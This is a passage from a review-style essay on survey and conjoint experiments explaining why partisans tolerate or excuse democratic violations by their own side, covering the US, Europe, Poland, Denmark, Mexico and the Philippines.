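Voters who turned away from the candidate saw them as less ethical, less competent and further from their own policy views. This makes it harder to separate policy from democracy, as the basic model does. A request to Russia, for example, may lose votes partly because voters infer something from it about the candidate's foreign policy.

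### Fear that the other side will go first

A partisan who values democracy may still excuse her own side's violations if she expects the other side to destroy democracy. *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Braley et al., 2023) calls this a "subversion dilemma". It adapts the idea from the study of war, where a state that fears attack may strike first even though it would prefer peace.

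They liken the situation to a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does. In such a game, however, reassurance would be useless, because betrayal pays in any case. Their argument fits an assurance game better, in which each side prefers to keep the rules as long as the other side does. Suppose a partisan values the outcomes like this:

| | Opponents keep the rules | Opponents break the rules |
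|---|---|---|
| Her side keeps the rules | 3 | 0 |
| Her side breaks the rules | 2 | 1 |

If q is the probability that her opponents will break the rules, keeping the rules is worth 3(1 − q) to her on average, and breaking them is worth 2(1 − q) + q, or 2 − q. Keeping them is better as long as q is below one half. A partisan who thinks the chance is 60% will want her side to break the rules first. If she learns that it is only 40%, she will want her side to keep them, even though she values democracy no more than before.

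Braley and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans both greatly overestimated how willing the other side was to undermine democracy, and by similar amounts. People who overestimated this willingness more were more willing to undermine democracy themselves. This relationship held after the researchers accounted for dislike of the other party, strength of partisanship, extreme policy views and ethnic antagonism.

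They then tested whether correcting the mistake would change people's attitudes. Participants answered seven questions about the other side's commitment to democracy, and one group learned after each question what opposing partisans had actually said in a survey. Compared with people who got no feedback, this group became less willing to undermine democracy and less likely to vote for undemocratic candidates. In the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a much larger test that compared 25 treatments on 32,059 people, the correction reduced anti-democratic attitudes more than any other treatment.

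The effect also appears outside the American two-party system. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025), in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, repeated the study in Germany, where it is harder to say which party is a voter's opponent. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert democratic norms was 0.25 without the correction and 0.19 with it, a reduction of about a quarter. The standardized effect (a Cohen's d of 0.4) was 8% larger than the American one.

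The researchers assigned the correction at random, so this is strong evidence that fear contributes. But most of the willingness to subvert norms remained, so fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The American correction also made people feel warmer toward the other party, which could in principle have produced part of the effect.

It is less clear how mistaken the fears are. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* (Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys, with 2,200 Americans in total, that asked people to rate the importance of democratic characteristics such as fraud-free elections from 0 to 100. Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings were both about 90 and less than two points apart. But Democrats expected their own side to score 32 points higher than Republicans in the first survey and 39 points higher in the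 second. Republicans expected their own side to score 40 and 41 points higher.

People badly misjudge how the other side would answer a survey, but they may be less wrong about what it would do. The trade-off experiments show that someone can rate democracy at 90 and still vote for a politician who violates it. A Democrat who watched Republicans storm the Capitol in January 2021 had some reason to doubt their high ratings, as Pasek and colleagues recognize.

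People with more biased perceptions were also more willing to violate democratic norms to help their party, but this link was clear only among Republicans. Among Democrats it was absent in the first survey, weak in the second, and not significant when the researchers combined the two. The researchers did not change anyone's perceptions, so causation could also run the other way. People who want their side to break the rules have a motive to believe that the other side already does.

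Partisans may fear the other side's politicians more than its voters. When Pasek and colleagues asked about members of Congress, Democrats and Republicans each expected their own party's members to value democracy about 40 points more than the other party's. The Braley experiments corrected beliefs about ordinary partisans, and learning that those partisans are harmless may do little to reassure someone who fears their leaders.

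Fear also helps a politician who plans a violation. Braley and colleagues point to Trump's repeated claims since 2016 that Democrats were trying to steal elections, which let him present himself as the defender of democracy. They recommend reassuring Republicans about Democrats' intentions, but report that some Democrats find this perverse because they see Republicans as the ones breaking the rules. One Democrat's reaction could apply to either party. If an opposing leader really is attacking democracy, calming his critics would be a mistake, so reassurance is the right remedy only when the fears are exaggerated.

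### Warmth toward a winning party

Another explanation is that winning makes people like their party more, which makes them more willing to excuse it. An experiment with 1,155 Americans tested this in October 2024, weeks before the presidential election. One group read that their party was on course to win the presidency and both houses of Congress. A second group read the same text and then wrote about something they disliked about their party. A control group read an unrelated passage.

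News of a likely victory raised people's warmth toward their own party by 3.8 points on a 100-point scale but didn't change their feelings toward the other party. The writing task cancelled the increase. Respondents then rated five policies that a newly elected government might pursue, such as banning protests or prosecuting journalists who accuse the president of misconduct.

Warmth accounted for only a quarter of the estimated total effect of winning, raising support for the violations by about half a point on a 100-point scale where the average was 23. The remaining direct effect could be due to chance, though that doesn't show it is zero. The analysis that separates the two effects was not in the preregistered research plan.

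Compared with the control group, people who expected victory thought the violations would bring their party less political benefit. This seems to count against cold calculation, since one might expect people who were trading democracy for advantage to see more benefit. But a calculating supporter could give the same answer, because a party that is about to control the whole government has less need to break the rules. Extra warmth cannot explain the drop, because respondents who had done the writing task rated the benefits just as low.

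The experiment used a short text to produce a small change in feeling, and a real victory would probably produce a larger one. The experiment suggests that affection for one's own party contributes to the double standard, but does not show that it contributes much.

### Dislike of the other party

Many accounts of democratic decline blame *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing one. On this view, partisans who loathe the other side will forgive almost anything that keeps it out of power. Some surveys fit this. *Democracy Hypocrisy* (Goldman, Drutman and Pocasangre, 2024) found that the most affectively polarized Republicans were the least willing to accept defeat in the 2020 election.

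But reducing dislike does not reliably make people more protective of democracy. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) experimentally changed how people felt toward the other party and found no change in their support for democratic norms. Voelkel and colleagues (2022) tested treatments already known to reduce partisan dislike. The treatments reduced dislike again, but there was no convincing evidence that they reduced support for undemocratic candidates.

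The Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which Voelkel and colleagues published in 2024, supports the same conclusion. Many of its 25 treatments made people dislike their opponents less, but fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices. Those that reduced this support often corrected false beliefs about the other side, as the Braley treatment did. These results also make it less likely that the Braley correction worked merely by making people warmer toward their opponents.

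These experiments don't rule out dislike as a cause. A few minutes of friendly material may not undo years of hostility, and severe dislike could have effects that a small reduction does not reveal. Littvay and colleagues describe the research on affective polarization as mixed. Still, a strong partisan may both dislike her opponents and expect them to cheat, so the link that surveys find between dislike and tolerance of violations may be due to that expectation. Of the three explanations, fear has the best experimental support.

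### Support that is not partisan

Some people support undemocratic action for reasons that have little to do with party. In *The Three Logics of Illiberalism and Public Support for Executive Transgressions*, Labarre and Christoffersen (2026) asked Americans about letting Trump break the law and giving him permanent emergency powers, proposals far more drastic than most of those in the candidate-choice experiments. They looked for three kinds of supporter: opportunists, who back violations that serve their party; people with authoritarian leanings, who want order; and people with antisocial personality traits, who find the rule-breaking itself attractive.

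All three helped predict support. For lawbreaking, antisocial traits accounted for more of the variation between respondents than partisan interest and authoritarian leanings combined, and they mattered even among people who had not voted for Trump. Populist attitudes, which commentators often associate with strongman politics, predicted less support for both proposals.

A violation makes a candidate more appealing to a voter who enjoys rule-breaking, so a lower π or less fear of the other party would not change that voter's mind. But traits like this can account for much of the variation in support even if few people have them, because a trait can sharply separate a small group of enthusiasts from everyone else. The survey is also correlational, so it cannot establish that the traits cause the support.

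Goldman and colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same Americans between 2017 and 2022, and classified about 8% as consistently authoritarian, meaning that they kept endorsing political violence or an alternative to democracy such as army rule. Only 27% gave the pro-democratic answer to every question in every survey. When the researchers added scenarios in which a president acts alone without clear constitutional authority, the consistently pro-democratic share fell to 8%. Most people are in between, and their answers often depend on which party stands to gain.

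Ethnic attitudes may matter too. Larry Bartels, a political scientist featured in the Niskanen Center's *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding*, found that large numbers of Republicans were willing to accept anti-democratic moves. He traced this to ethnic antagonism rather than support for Trump.

### Whether Republicans and Democrats differ

The two parties look similar in experiments with invented candidates. In Graham and Svolik's contests between the parties, undemocratic Democrats lost 9.9 points and undemocratic Republicans 10.9, a difference well within the margin of error. Supporters of both parties applied the double standard about equally strongly.

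When surveys ask about norms, the parties differ modestly. The preprint *Democratic Hypocrisy* (2020), an early version of Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay's study, reports that Republicans were more approving of violations than Democrats whichever party governed, although both parties became more approving when they held power. In the later surveys by Littvay and colleagues, average support for the sixteen violations was 34.1% among Republicans and 31.1% among Democrats. Which party was more supportive depended on the violation, with Democrats more willing to change the size of the Supreme Court and Republicans more willing to reject election results.

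Goldman and colleagues found the sharpest contrast by comparing the same people's views under two presidents. The share of Republicans who wanted Congress to oversee the president rose from 65% in 2019, under Trump, to 92% in 2022, under Biden. Republicans' support for media scrutiny of politicians rose from 63% to 85%. Democrats' views on these questions differed by only about 6 points.

Two presidents are a small sample, and Republicans may have been reacting to Trump in particular. In the same surveys, 81% of Republicans said in September 2020 that it was important for the loser of an election to acknowledge the winner. Yet of that group, 53% later said it was appropriate for Trump never to concede, and 43% approved of Republican legislators reassigning votes to him. Democrats did not face the same test because their candidate won the only presidential election the surveys covered.

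*Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Paul Teas, which suggest that the parties differ more over particular issues than over democracy in general. In the first experiment, with 980 participants, Republicans objected less than Democrats to drastic limits on mail-in voting, even when the limits did not help their party. Republicans also relaxed their objections more than Democrats did when a violation helped their own side.

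In a second experiment with 1,372 people, the violation was instead a governor cutting election funding so that polling places closed, or a president labeling a political group as terrorists, which barred its members from running for office. This time Democrats and Republicans responded almost identically, and both were more lenient when their own side gained. Teas attributes the earlier difference to years of political attacks on mail-in voting. If he is right, leaders can create a gap between the parties by persuading their followers that a particular democratic practice is suspect.

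One party can be more dangerous to democracy than the other even if their voters have similar double standards. Littvay and colleagues cite expert ratings that placed the Republican Party of 2019 closer to the ruling parties of Turkey, India and Hungary than to mainstream European conservatives. They also cite a study of all fifty states that found Republican control of state government sharply reduced democratic performance between 2000 and 2018. An equal double standard gives a party's leaders more protection when they violate democracy more often.

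## How voters overlook or excuse a violation

A voter who learns that her party stuffed ballot boxes may still support it for several reasons. She may refuse to believe the report. She may believe it but decide that the cheating was trivial or that her party's leaders were not to blame. Or she may accept that her party cheated and think less of it, but still prefer it to the alternative. To tell these responses apart, researchers have to measure whether voters believe the report, how serious they think the cheating was, whom they blame, and whether their opinion of the party changes, as well as how they vote.

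### From the report to the vote

Aarslew (2022), in *Why Don't Partisans Sanction Electoral Malpractice?*, separated three steps in a voter's response to cheating: believing that it happened, judging how illegitimate it was, and deciding whether it is bad enough to change sides. The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 2,500 adults in Denmark and about 2,500 in Mexico in the winter of 2020–21. Respondents first said how much they liked each of two large Danish or three large Mexican parties. They then read a short text about an election won by one of those parties, chosen at random. For three quarters of respondents, the text said it had "become clear" that the party had bought votes, pressured voters or stuffed ballot boxes on a large scale. The rest read about the number of televised debates instead.

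They then rated how fair the election was, the new government's right to make binding decisions, and how much they liked that government. If supporters of the guilty party denied the cheating, their fairness ratings would barely fall. If they admitted it but excused their party, their fairness ratings would fall as much as everyone else's, but their ratings of the government would fall less.

Neither happened. News of cheating lowered the fairness ratings by 1.68 standard deviations in Denmark and 0.83 in Mexico, which are very large effects for a few sentences. Liking for the government fell by 37 points out of 100 in Denmark and 20 in Mexico. The party's supporters lowered all three ratings, much as its opponents did.

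Strong supporters of the guilty party lost more points of goodwill than its strong opponents did, because they started with more. They lost a smaller share of their starting level, 48% compared with 60% for opponents in Denmark and 31% compared with 40% in Mexico. Aarslew concludes that there was no double standard. The percentages are consistent with a mild one, but they are hard to interpret, since an opponent who starts at 2 out of 10 loses half of her goodwill by dropping one point.

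Party loyalty mattered at the third step. The table compares people who read that a party they liked had cheated with people who read that a party they disliked had won cleanly. The differences are in points out of 100, and a positive number means the cheating government was better liked.

| Who rated the cheating party, and who rated the clean one | Denmark | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Strong supporters, strong opponents | +30 | +38 |
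| Moderate supporters, strong opponents | +13.5 | +24 |
| Strong supporters, moderate opponents | +6 | +17 |

The Danish 6-point gap could be due to chance. Among Danes with only moderate feelings in both directions, the clean government was 10 points ahead. Dislike of the alternative therefore seems to protect a party that cheats, and a voter with a tolerable third party might well leave. Each respondent rated only one government, though, so these results compare groups of respondents and don't show anyone choosing between governments.

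Strong Danish partisans recognized their own party's cheating. They rated its government 2.64 on a five-point scale of legitimacy, while strong opponents of a party that had won cleanly rated its government 3.17. Mexicans were more forgiving. Strong partisans there rated their own party's cheating government as legitimate as a clean government from a party they felt neutral about.

These respondents could hardly deny the cheating, because the text presented it as established fact. Aarslew points out that studies finding biased judgments gave people more ambiguous information, and that neither Denmark nor Mexico has strongly partisan media. In the United States, Hungary or Turkey, a party accused of fraud can count on friendly outlets to dispute the facts, so its supporters may never reach the third step.

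### Redefining what is democratic

Voters would find it hard to call ballot stuffing democratic, but many other violations are easier to describe that way. *Rationalizing Democracy* (Krishnarajan 2022) argues that people do this to fit their policy preferences. In Graham and Svolik's account, a voter knows that her candidate is undemocratic and accepts this to get other things she wants. Krishnarajan thinks that she often avoids this trade-off by persuading herself that the candidate's behavior is democratic. The same bias makes a politician who follows every rule start to look undemocratic to her if he pursues policies she dislikes.

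To test this, researchers need to vary two things separately: whether a politician breaks democratic rules, and whether the respondent wants the politician's policies. Suppose a voter who favors less immigration rates how democratic four politicians are, from 0 to 10. These ratings are invented:

| | Wants less immigration | Wants more immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 9 | 6 |
| Breaks the rules | 6 | 3 |

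If she knowingly traded democracy for policy, the two columns would be identical. Here she still notices the violation, which lowers either politician's score by 3 points. But the rule-breaker she agrees with seems to her exactly as democratic as the rule-follower she opposes, so she can vote for the rule-breaker without feeling that she has given anything up.

Krishnarajan ran survey experiments in the United States and in 22 democracies worldwide, and found strong support for both halves of the argument. He concluded that this bias in perception, rather than deliberate acceptance, drives the widespread approval of undemocratic behavior. His shorter account, *'Rationalising democracy'*, more cautiously calls the bias one possible explanation for why elected leaders so often escape punishment. The cautious version is easier to defend, because the partisans in Aarslew's study conceded that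 their party had cheated and preferred it anyway.

Votes alone cannot show which account is right. In Graham and Svolik's formula, the penalty for a violation is δ times M, or how much the voter cares about democracy times how undemocratic she considers the candidate, so a voter who cares half as much will vote the same way as one who sees half as much wrong. The earlier ratings in their survey don't settle the question either, because someone who condemns a practice in the abstract may see it differently when a candidate who promises what she wants adopts it.

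One objection to Krishnarajan's argument is that a violation in a survey experiment can be so subtle that people could reasonably call it democratic. This could explain why people are lenient on average, but not why they are more lenient when they like the policy, because the computer randomly pairs policies with behaviors. It also does not explain why people call ordinary behavior undemocratic, since that behavior involves no violation. The objection does limit how far the result extends. People have the most room for bias when the rules are vague, and Aarslew's results suggest that the bias shrinks when the violation is blatant and nobody disputes the facts.

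Another doubt about these ratings is that some respondents may call a politician "undemocratic" only to express dislike. Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, note that people readily apply the label to policies they don't want, but that nobody has established whether the label then makes a policy less attractive. If it doesn't, the ratings reflect how people use the word more than why they vote as they do.

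### Sincere disagreement

Some voters may not need to excuse a violation, because they never believed in the rule the politician broke. *The demand side of democratic backsliding* (Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen, 2025) examined this possibility in Poland in the summer of 2021, when the Law and Justice party (PiS) had spent six years bringing courts and public media under its control.

They distinguished three ideas of democracy. In the liberal one, courts, rights and independent media limit the government. In the majoritarian one, whatever an elected majority decides is democratic. In the authoritarian one, a government earns its legitimacy by keeping order. Respondents rated how essential various features were to democracy. Each person got a separate score for each idea, since people can hold more than one.

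The 1,979 respondents in the final sample then chose twelve times between candidates for parliament, whose positions matched the same three ideas. For example, a candidate might want judges to be appointed by agreement between the parties, by the government, or by the leader of the ruling party. A candidate might also want public television to report independently, justify government policy, or defend the government against criticism.

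Respondents also used a seven-point scale to rate all 24 candidates they saw. This gave Wunsch and colleagues enough data to estimate how much a non-liberal position lowered a candidate's rating for each respondent, whereas the usual average would hide differences between respondents.

*Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* (Dolan, 2025) found that people with a stronger liberal idea of democracy punished non-liberal candidates more, even compared with others who supported the same party. It found no strong evidence that voters with majoritarian or authoritarian ideas rewarded candidates who attacked the courts, which would be expected if voters simply looked for candidates who shared their views. These voters mostly seemed not to care much either way.

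Indifference may be common in the United States too. The Conversation's *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy* reports that as many as 52% of American voters neither support nor oppose some antidemocratic practices. Earlier researchers tended to assume that if 8% of people support making it harder for opponents to vote, the other 92% oppose it. Voters with no opinion about a practice have no need to excuse it and will not punish it.

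Commitment to liberal democracy also appears to help where party loyalty is strong. *Study reveals which values actually stop voters from supporting antidemocratic politicians* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in *Public Opinion Quarterly* which found that party heavily influenced people's votes, but that those personally committed to liberal democratic institutions were better able to resist antidemocratic candidates. This agrees with the Polish result and with Svolik's experiments. However, researchers cannot assign such a commitment at random, so something else about committed people, such as their education or interest in politics, may partly explain the difference.

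Even people who value democracy may not see a conflict where political scientists do. De Simone, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting democracy while tolerating autocracy*, find little evidence that Europeans are giving up on democracy, but they find that many do not think democracy excludes authoritarian rule. Education most consistently separates those who see a contradiction from those who don't.

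People also seem to react more strongly to violations that scholars consider less serious. Dollbaum (2026), in *Do citizens care more about deliberative values than electoral democracy?*, reports an experiment with 5,303 people in the United States, England, Germany and Italy. Respondents disapproved significantly more of violations of deliberative norms, which concern how people should argue in politics, than of threats to core electoral institutions. This held in all four countries, whether the offender was a candidate, a legislator or a journalist. A leader who takes over the election commission but stays polite might therefore alarm people less than one who only insults opponents.

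### Telling motive from belief

A Pole who says that the elected government should choose the judges may hold this majoritarian view whoever is in power, or only while her own party governs. The Polish experiment cannot fully separate the two, because respondents answered while PiS was in power. Wunsch and colleagues cite research in which supporters of governing parties tended to be more majoritarian than opposition supporters, as one would expect if people adjust their principles to their interests.

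The clearest test is to compare people's answers when different parties benefit, as Littvay and colleagues did with the question about shutting down Congress. Only 11% accepted a shutdown by the other party's president, while support was 16 points higher for a president of their own party. If the two groups of partisans are otherwise alike, at most 11% would accept a shutdown by either party's president, and the extra 16 points of support depend on who is in office.

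That still doesn't prove that anyone redefined democracy. A respondent may think a shutdown equally undemocratic under either president, but trust her own party's president to use the power well. To find out, researchers would have to ask how democratic the shutdown is as well as whether it is justified. They could also ask half of the respondents to state the rule before learning which party broke it, and the other half afterwards. If people bend their definitions, the second group will state rules that favor their own side.

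PiS's loss of power after the October 2023 election offers another test. If researchers interviewed the same PiS voters before and after, the sincere majoritarians would still say that the government may choose the judges, even with their opponents in power. Those who had adopted the view for convenience would go back to supporting independent courts.

The remedy may depend on why a voter overlooks or excuses a violation. Explaining why courts should restrain a majority could help a voter who has never understood the reasons. But a voter who already understands them when the other party governs needs something else, such as criticism from people on her own side.

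### Subverting democracy to save it

Politicians also give voters excuses for a violation. Bor and Mazepus tested two common ones in two vignette experiments with 5,008 respondents. In the first, a leader claims that winning a majority gives the government the right to change the rules. In the second, the leader claims that the opposing party is the real threat to democracy, so the government has to act against it. This excuse appeals to the fear, discussed in the previous section, that the other side will subvert democracy first.

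The American experiment took place in the five days before the 2024 presidential election. Its 3,008 respondents read a mock news article about a state law that let the secretary of state, who oversees elections, appoint special commissioners in counties with suspected fraud and order new elections. Versions of the article differed in which party had passed the law and whether that party's spokesperson gave the majority excuse, gave the threat excuse, or declined to comment. In every version, opponents and a nonpartisan group criticized the law.

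The Polish experiment measured 2,000 respondents' support for a law that gave the government control over public media. The party behind the law was either the respondent's favorite or her least favorite. The table shows how much each factor changed support for the law, in points out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What changed | United States | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own party passed the law | +10 (8 to 13) | +20 (18 to 23) |
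| Majority excuse, compared with none | +0.4 (−3 to 3) | +2 (−1 to 6) |
| Threat excuse, compared with none | +1 (−2 to 4) | +4 (1 to 7) |

The excuses made no detectable difference in the United States and very little in Poland. Many Americans had not taken them in. Only 59% could identify the spokesperson's reason afterwards, and only 56% remembered which party had passed the law. Among attentive readers the excuses added 5 or 6 points, while the effect of party rose to 27. (Attentive readers may differ from the rest in other ways, so these figures are less reliable.)

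In Poland, Bor and Mazepus made people who failed a memory check reread the article before giving their opinion, which helps to show how well the excuses can work when people notice them. The excuses raised support by 6 to 8 points among people who liked the governing party, who were already the most willing to accept the law. They had no effect on people who disliked the party.

These results do not show that excuses are useless. The American article and the question about support for the law both described it as a measure against fraud. Even respondents whose version included no comment from the spokesperson had therefore been given a respectable reason for the law, and the experiment measured only the effect of adding another. Every version also included critics, who may have made the excuses less effective. Excuses could work better in a country where the government controls the news.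 Bor and Mazepus cite experiments in Britain and Spain in which a majoritarian justification won support for expanding executive power or weakening the courts.

Alternatively, the size of the party effect may mean that supporters need little help from a spokesperson because they supply their own excuses, as Krishnarajan's argument would predict. The experiment did not record their reasons in enough detail to confirm this, but its results suggest that clever rhetoric matters less than having a loyal party.

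### An emergency decree

Suppose a president's party loses a legislative election. The president says the winners rigged it and issues an emergency decree that stops the new legislature from meeting for ninety days while a commission investigates. Voters disagree about whether the president is staging a coup or defending the constitution.

Leaders have presented violations of democracy as ways to promote or protect it. Bor and Mazepus quote Alberto Fujimori saying that his 1992 self-coup in Peru would lead to "a legitimate and effective democracy", and South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol saying that he declared martial law in 2024 to protect "freedom, democracy, and constitutional order".

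The two voters may have the same idea of democracy and disagree only about whether the fraud took place. If it did, seating the winners would violate democracy, and a short delay might be defensible. Aarslew's respondents never faced this problem, because the text told them who had cheated. Here the evidence is disputed, and each voter probably hears about it from sources that favor her side.

Or voters may agree about the facts but disagree about the rule. A majoritarian might say that a president elected by the whole nation can overrule a legislature, while a liberal would want a court to decide. According to *"Democratic" if it is expedient, "undemocratic" if it is not* (Kawanaka 2024), political scientists broadly agree on two basic standards: all adult citizens can take part in elections, and groups with different opinions can compete freely. Keeping elected opponents out of the legislature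 plainly threatens the second standard, but this does not settle what to do if the opponents broke it first.

Other supporters may care about neither argument and back the decree because they want order or like rule-breaking, two of the motives that Christoffersen examined. An opinion poll on the day of the decree could not tell these groups apart. Asking them a month earlier who should decide whether an election was fraudulent, how long an emergency may last, and whether a president of the other party should have the same powers would have helped. Their later reactions would reveal more. If the courts find no serious fraud, or the president extends the decree after ninety days, a voter who supported it because of the alleged fraud should turn against it. A voter who quickly finds a new reason to support it probably wasn't supporting it because of the fraud. But even a sincere voter may change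 her mind only after the president has governed for three months without a legislature, when opposing him could be much harder.

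## How far the finding holds across countries

The American experiments bear on two easily confused claims: that voters on average punish a politician who violates democracy, and that enough of his own party's voters leave to defeat him. Evidence that voters punish violations doesn't establish that the electoral check works, because a popular leader could lose votes over every violation and still win every election.

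Researchers have found that voters punish violations of democracy in almost every country studied, but they disagree about how many voters will abandon their own party over them. *Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians?* (2026), a Danish review of the literature, concludes that most voters put party loyalty above democratic principles and therefore accept undemocratic behavior from their own side. Scoggins, who reanalyzed many of the experiments, concludes that in long-standing democracies enough partisans switch to the other party to make democratic decline highly unlikely.

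### The experiments outside the United States

In the fall of 2020, the political scientist Kristian Frederiksen ran a candidate-choice experiment in five countries on three continents. He published part of the results in *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?* (2022). His dissertation, *Support and Opposition to Undemocratic Politicians* (Frederiksen, 2023), contains the rest, as well as an experiment in England on what happens when voters can choose a third party.

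*In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues, 2023) applied Svolik's design to seven European countries. *Guardians of Democracy or Passive Bystanders?* (2023) tested voters in Finland, which has many parties and a tradition of compromise between them. Scoggins added a new experiment in the Philippines, and *Why democrats abandon democracy* (Fossati, Muhtadi and Warburton, 2022) studied Indonesia, where few people identify with a party.

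| Study and place | Design and sample | Average punishment | Loyalty despite a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederiksen: United States, United Kingdom, Czech Republic, Mexico, South Korea | Candidate choice, about 14,000 people | Found in all five countries | People seem unwilling to switch to a party they strongly dislike |
| Frederiksen: England | Choice between two or three parties, 2,100 people | Found for candidates of the respondent's own party | A third party does not increase defection |
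| Svolik and colleagues: Estonia, Germany, Poland, Serbia, Spain, Sweden, Ukraine | Candidate choice, representative samples | Varies with the respondent's party | Highest on the illiberal right and among non-voters |
| *Guardians of Democracy or Passive Bystanders?*: Finland | Conjoint on how favorably people see a leader, 1,030 people | Stronger among people satisfied with democracy | Some groups condone violations that benefit them |
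| Scoggins: Philippines | Candidate choice, just before the 2022 presidential election | Found reliably in the pooled earlier studies | 67% of the incumbent bloc's supporters stay |
| Fossati and colleagues: Indonesia | Four experiments on attitudes | Not a test of votes | Party and leader cues raise support for illiberal measures |

The size of the punishment varies widely. *Young People Punish Undemocratic Behaviour Less Than Older People* (Frederiksen 2023) combined 17 samples from ten countries, including Brazil, India, Italy, Poland and South Africa. Undemocratic behavior reduced support in all of them, by 1.5 to 25.5 percentage points. The pooled estimates were between 3.5 and 5.5 points.

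These figures can't be used to rank countries, because respondents in some samples chose between two candidates, while those in others rated a single leader of their own party. Frederiksen also converted several rating scales into percentage points, so the figures are only roughly comparable to shares of the vote.

### Equal punishment and unequal support

Respondents in the five-country experiment saw ten pairs of candidates for president or prime minister. Each candidate had a party, positions on redistribution and a moral issue such as abortion, and a reputation for handling the economy and fighting corruption. The undemocratic candidates wanted to close polling stations in areas that supported their opponents, ignore court rulings, harass journalists, or fight opponents in the streets if provoked. Respondents said on a five-point scale how likely they were to vote for each candidate.

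Frederiksen found that a violation lowered a candidate's rating by less than half a point on average, and by about as much when respondents liked the candidate's party as when they disliked it. Candidates who had a reputation for competence or shared the respondent's policies lost, if anything, slightly more than others. Frederiksen had expected respondents to be more lenient in all three cases. Other researchers later reran the analysis of competence from scratch and got the same results.

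A candidate can receive the full penalty and still come out ahead. Suppose a violation lowers any candidate's rating by 0.3 points, and a voter rates candidates who respect democracy at 3.8 if they belong to her party and 2.2 if they belong to the other. Her party's violator drops to 3.5, still far ahead of an opponent who respects democracy. Frederiksen likewise concludes that people seem unwilling to leave a party they like for one they strongly dislike, or a very competent politician for a very incompetent one, over undemocratic behavior.

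Frederiksen's result challenges Graham and Svolik less than it may seem to, because their basic model also applies the same penalty to every violator, regardless of party. Frederiksen measured how far each candidate's rating dropped, while Graham and Svolik counted how many votes changed.

The results conflict on whether voters are more lenient toward their own side. Graham and Svolik estimated that a violation by a co-partisan counts only about half as much as one by an opponent, while Frederiksen found hardly any difference. The rating scale may explain part of this conflict. People who loathe a party may already give its candidates the lowest rating, so a violation cannot lower it further, which would make them look more even-handed than they are. This limit could also explain why competent candidates lose slightly more support than incompetent ones, who have less to lose.

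The studies also used different comparison candidates. Graham and Svolik's had a bland record, while Frederiksen's had taken a stand for democracy, for instance by wanting to keep every polling station open. The penalty he measured therefore includes any credit voters give for defending democratic rules.

### How the same data support opposite conclusions

For Scoggins, the contest that matters most is one in which a voter must choose between an undemocratic candidate of her own party and a democratic one from the other. Graham and Svolik's figures for that contest show how a researcher could reach either conclusion. When a candidate had committed a violation, 54.76% of his own party's voters chose him, as did 24.36% of the other party's. In an electorate divided equally between the two parties, his share of the vote would be

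(54.76 + 24.36) / 2 = 39.6%

It is discouraging that most of the violator's party stayed with him, since this suggests that partisans put party first, but reassuring that he still lost by more than 20 points.

Graham and Svolik are pessimistic because they estimate a penalty of only 3.5 points in realistic contests. That loss would overturn a lead of up to 7 points, but only about 5% of winners in the 2016 House elections had a lead that small. They conclude that in the overwhelming majority of districts, a candidate from the larger party could openly violate a democratic principle and still win.

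Their argument is stronger for safe seats than for national office, because US presidential elections are often close enough for 3.5 points to decide them. But experiments that assign policies at random tend to overestimate defection, and pooling more of them doesn't correct this.

Events since 2022 also count against the optimistic reading. The United States is a long-standing democracy, and V-Dem lowered its liberal democracy score by almost a quarter in 2025, after voters returned Trump to office. One case can't refute a claim about what is likely, and voters had many reasons for their choice in 2024, but much of the experimental evidence comes from the United States.

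Whether loyalty saves a violator also depends on how many supporters he starts with. Let b be the share of voters in his bloc, L the share of the bloc who stay with him, and c the share of everyone else who vote for him. In a race between two candidates, he wins if

bL + (1 − b)c > 1/2

With Graham and Svolik's figures, L is about 0.55 and c is about 0.24, so his bloc would have to include roughly 84% of voters. In Scoggins's Philippine experiment, 67% of the incumbent bloc's supporters stayed loyal after learning of undemocratic behavior. If L is 0.67 and c is still 0.24 (an American figure, used only for illustration), a bloc of about 60% is enough. Few American politicians have that much support nationwide, but some leaders elsewhere do. The Philippines elects its president by plurality, so a candidate facing a divided opposition could win with less.

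Scoggins' warning therefore concerns new democracies where one leader is already dominant. The 67% figure is alarming because it comes from such a country. If a party had 45% of the vote, the same loyalty among its supporters would probably not prevent its defeat.

The formula leaves out people who don't vote. *Voting Against Autocracy* (Svolik 2023) distinguishes three ways voters can punish a violator: his supporters vote for an opponent (vote switching), his supporters stay home (disengagement), or people who would have stayed home vote against him (backlash). A supporter who abstains changes the margin by one vote, half as much as one who switches to the main opponent. So a leader could be in danger of losing even if hardly any of his supporters would vote for the other side.

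### Tolerance on Europe's illiberal right

The European experiments suggest that voters' tolerance for violations of democracy depends on which party they support. Across the seven countries, Svolik and colleagues found that supporters of the illiberal right and people who do not vote were especially tolerant. The researchers use "illiberal right" for parties on the extreme, populist, radical or nationalist right. In several countries, the non-voters leaned toward these parties and were just as tolerant of violations as the parties' supporters.

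Svolik and colleagues conclude that supporters of the illiberal right tolerate violations because they care little about democracy, rather than because they care so much about immigration or traditional values. In the earlier model, the explanation is a low δ, the weight on democracy, rather than a high α, the weight on policy.

The difference matters for any party that hopes to win these voters back. A voter with strong views on immigration and a normal attachment to democracy should leave an undemocratic party once a democratic rival offers a similar immigration policy. A voter who cares little about democracy would have no particular reason to switch, and might stay with the party out of habit or loyalty.

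It also means a national average can mislead. A country where most voters punish violations heavily may still be vulnerable if the party with the most tolerant supporters wins power, alone or in a coalition. The pattern held both where such parties had governed and where they had not, so these voters cannot all have become tolerant by getting used to an undemocratic government run by their own side.

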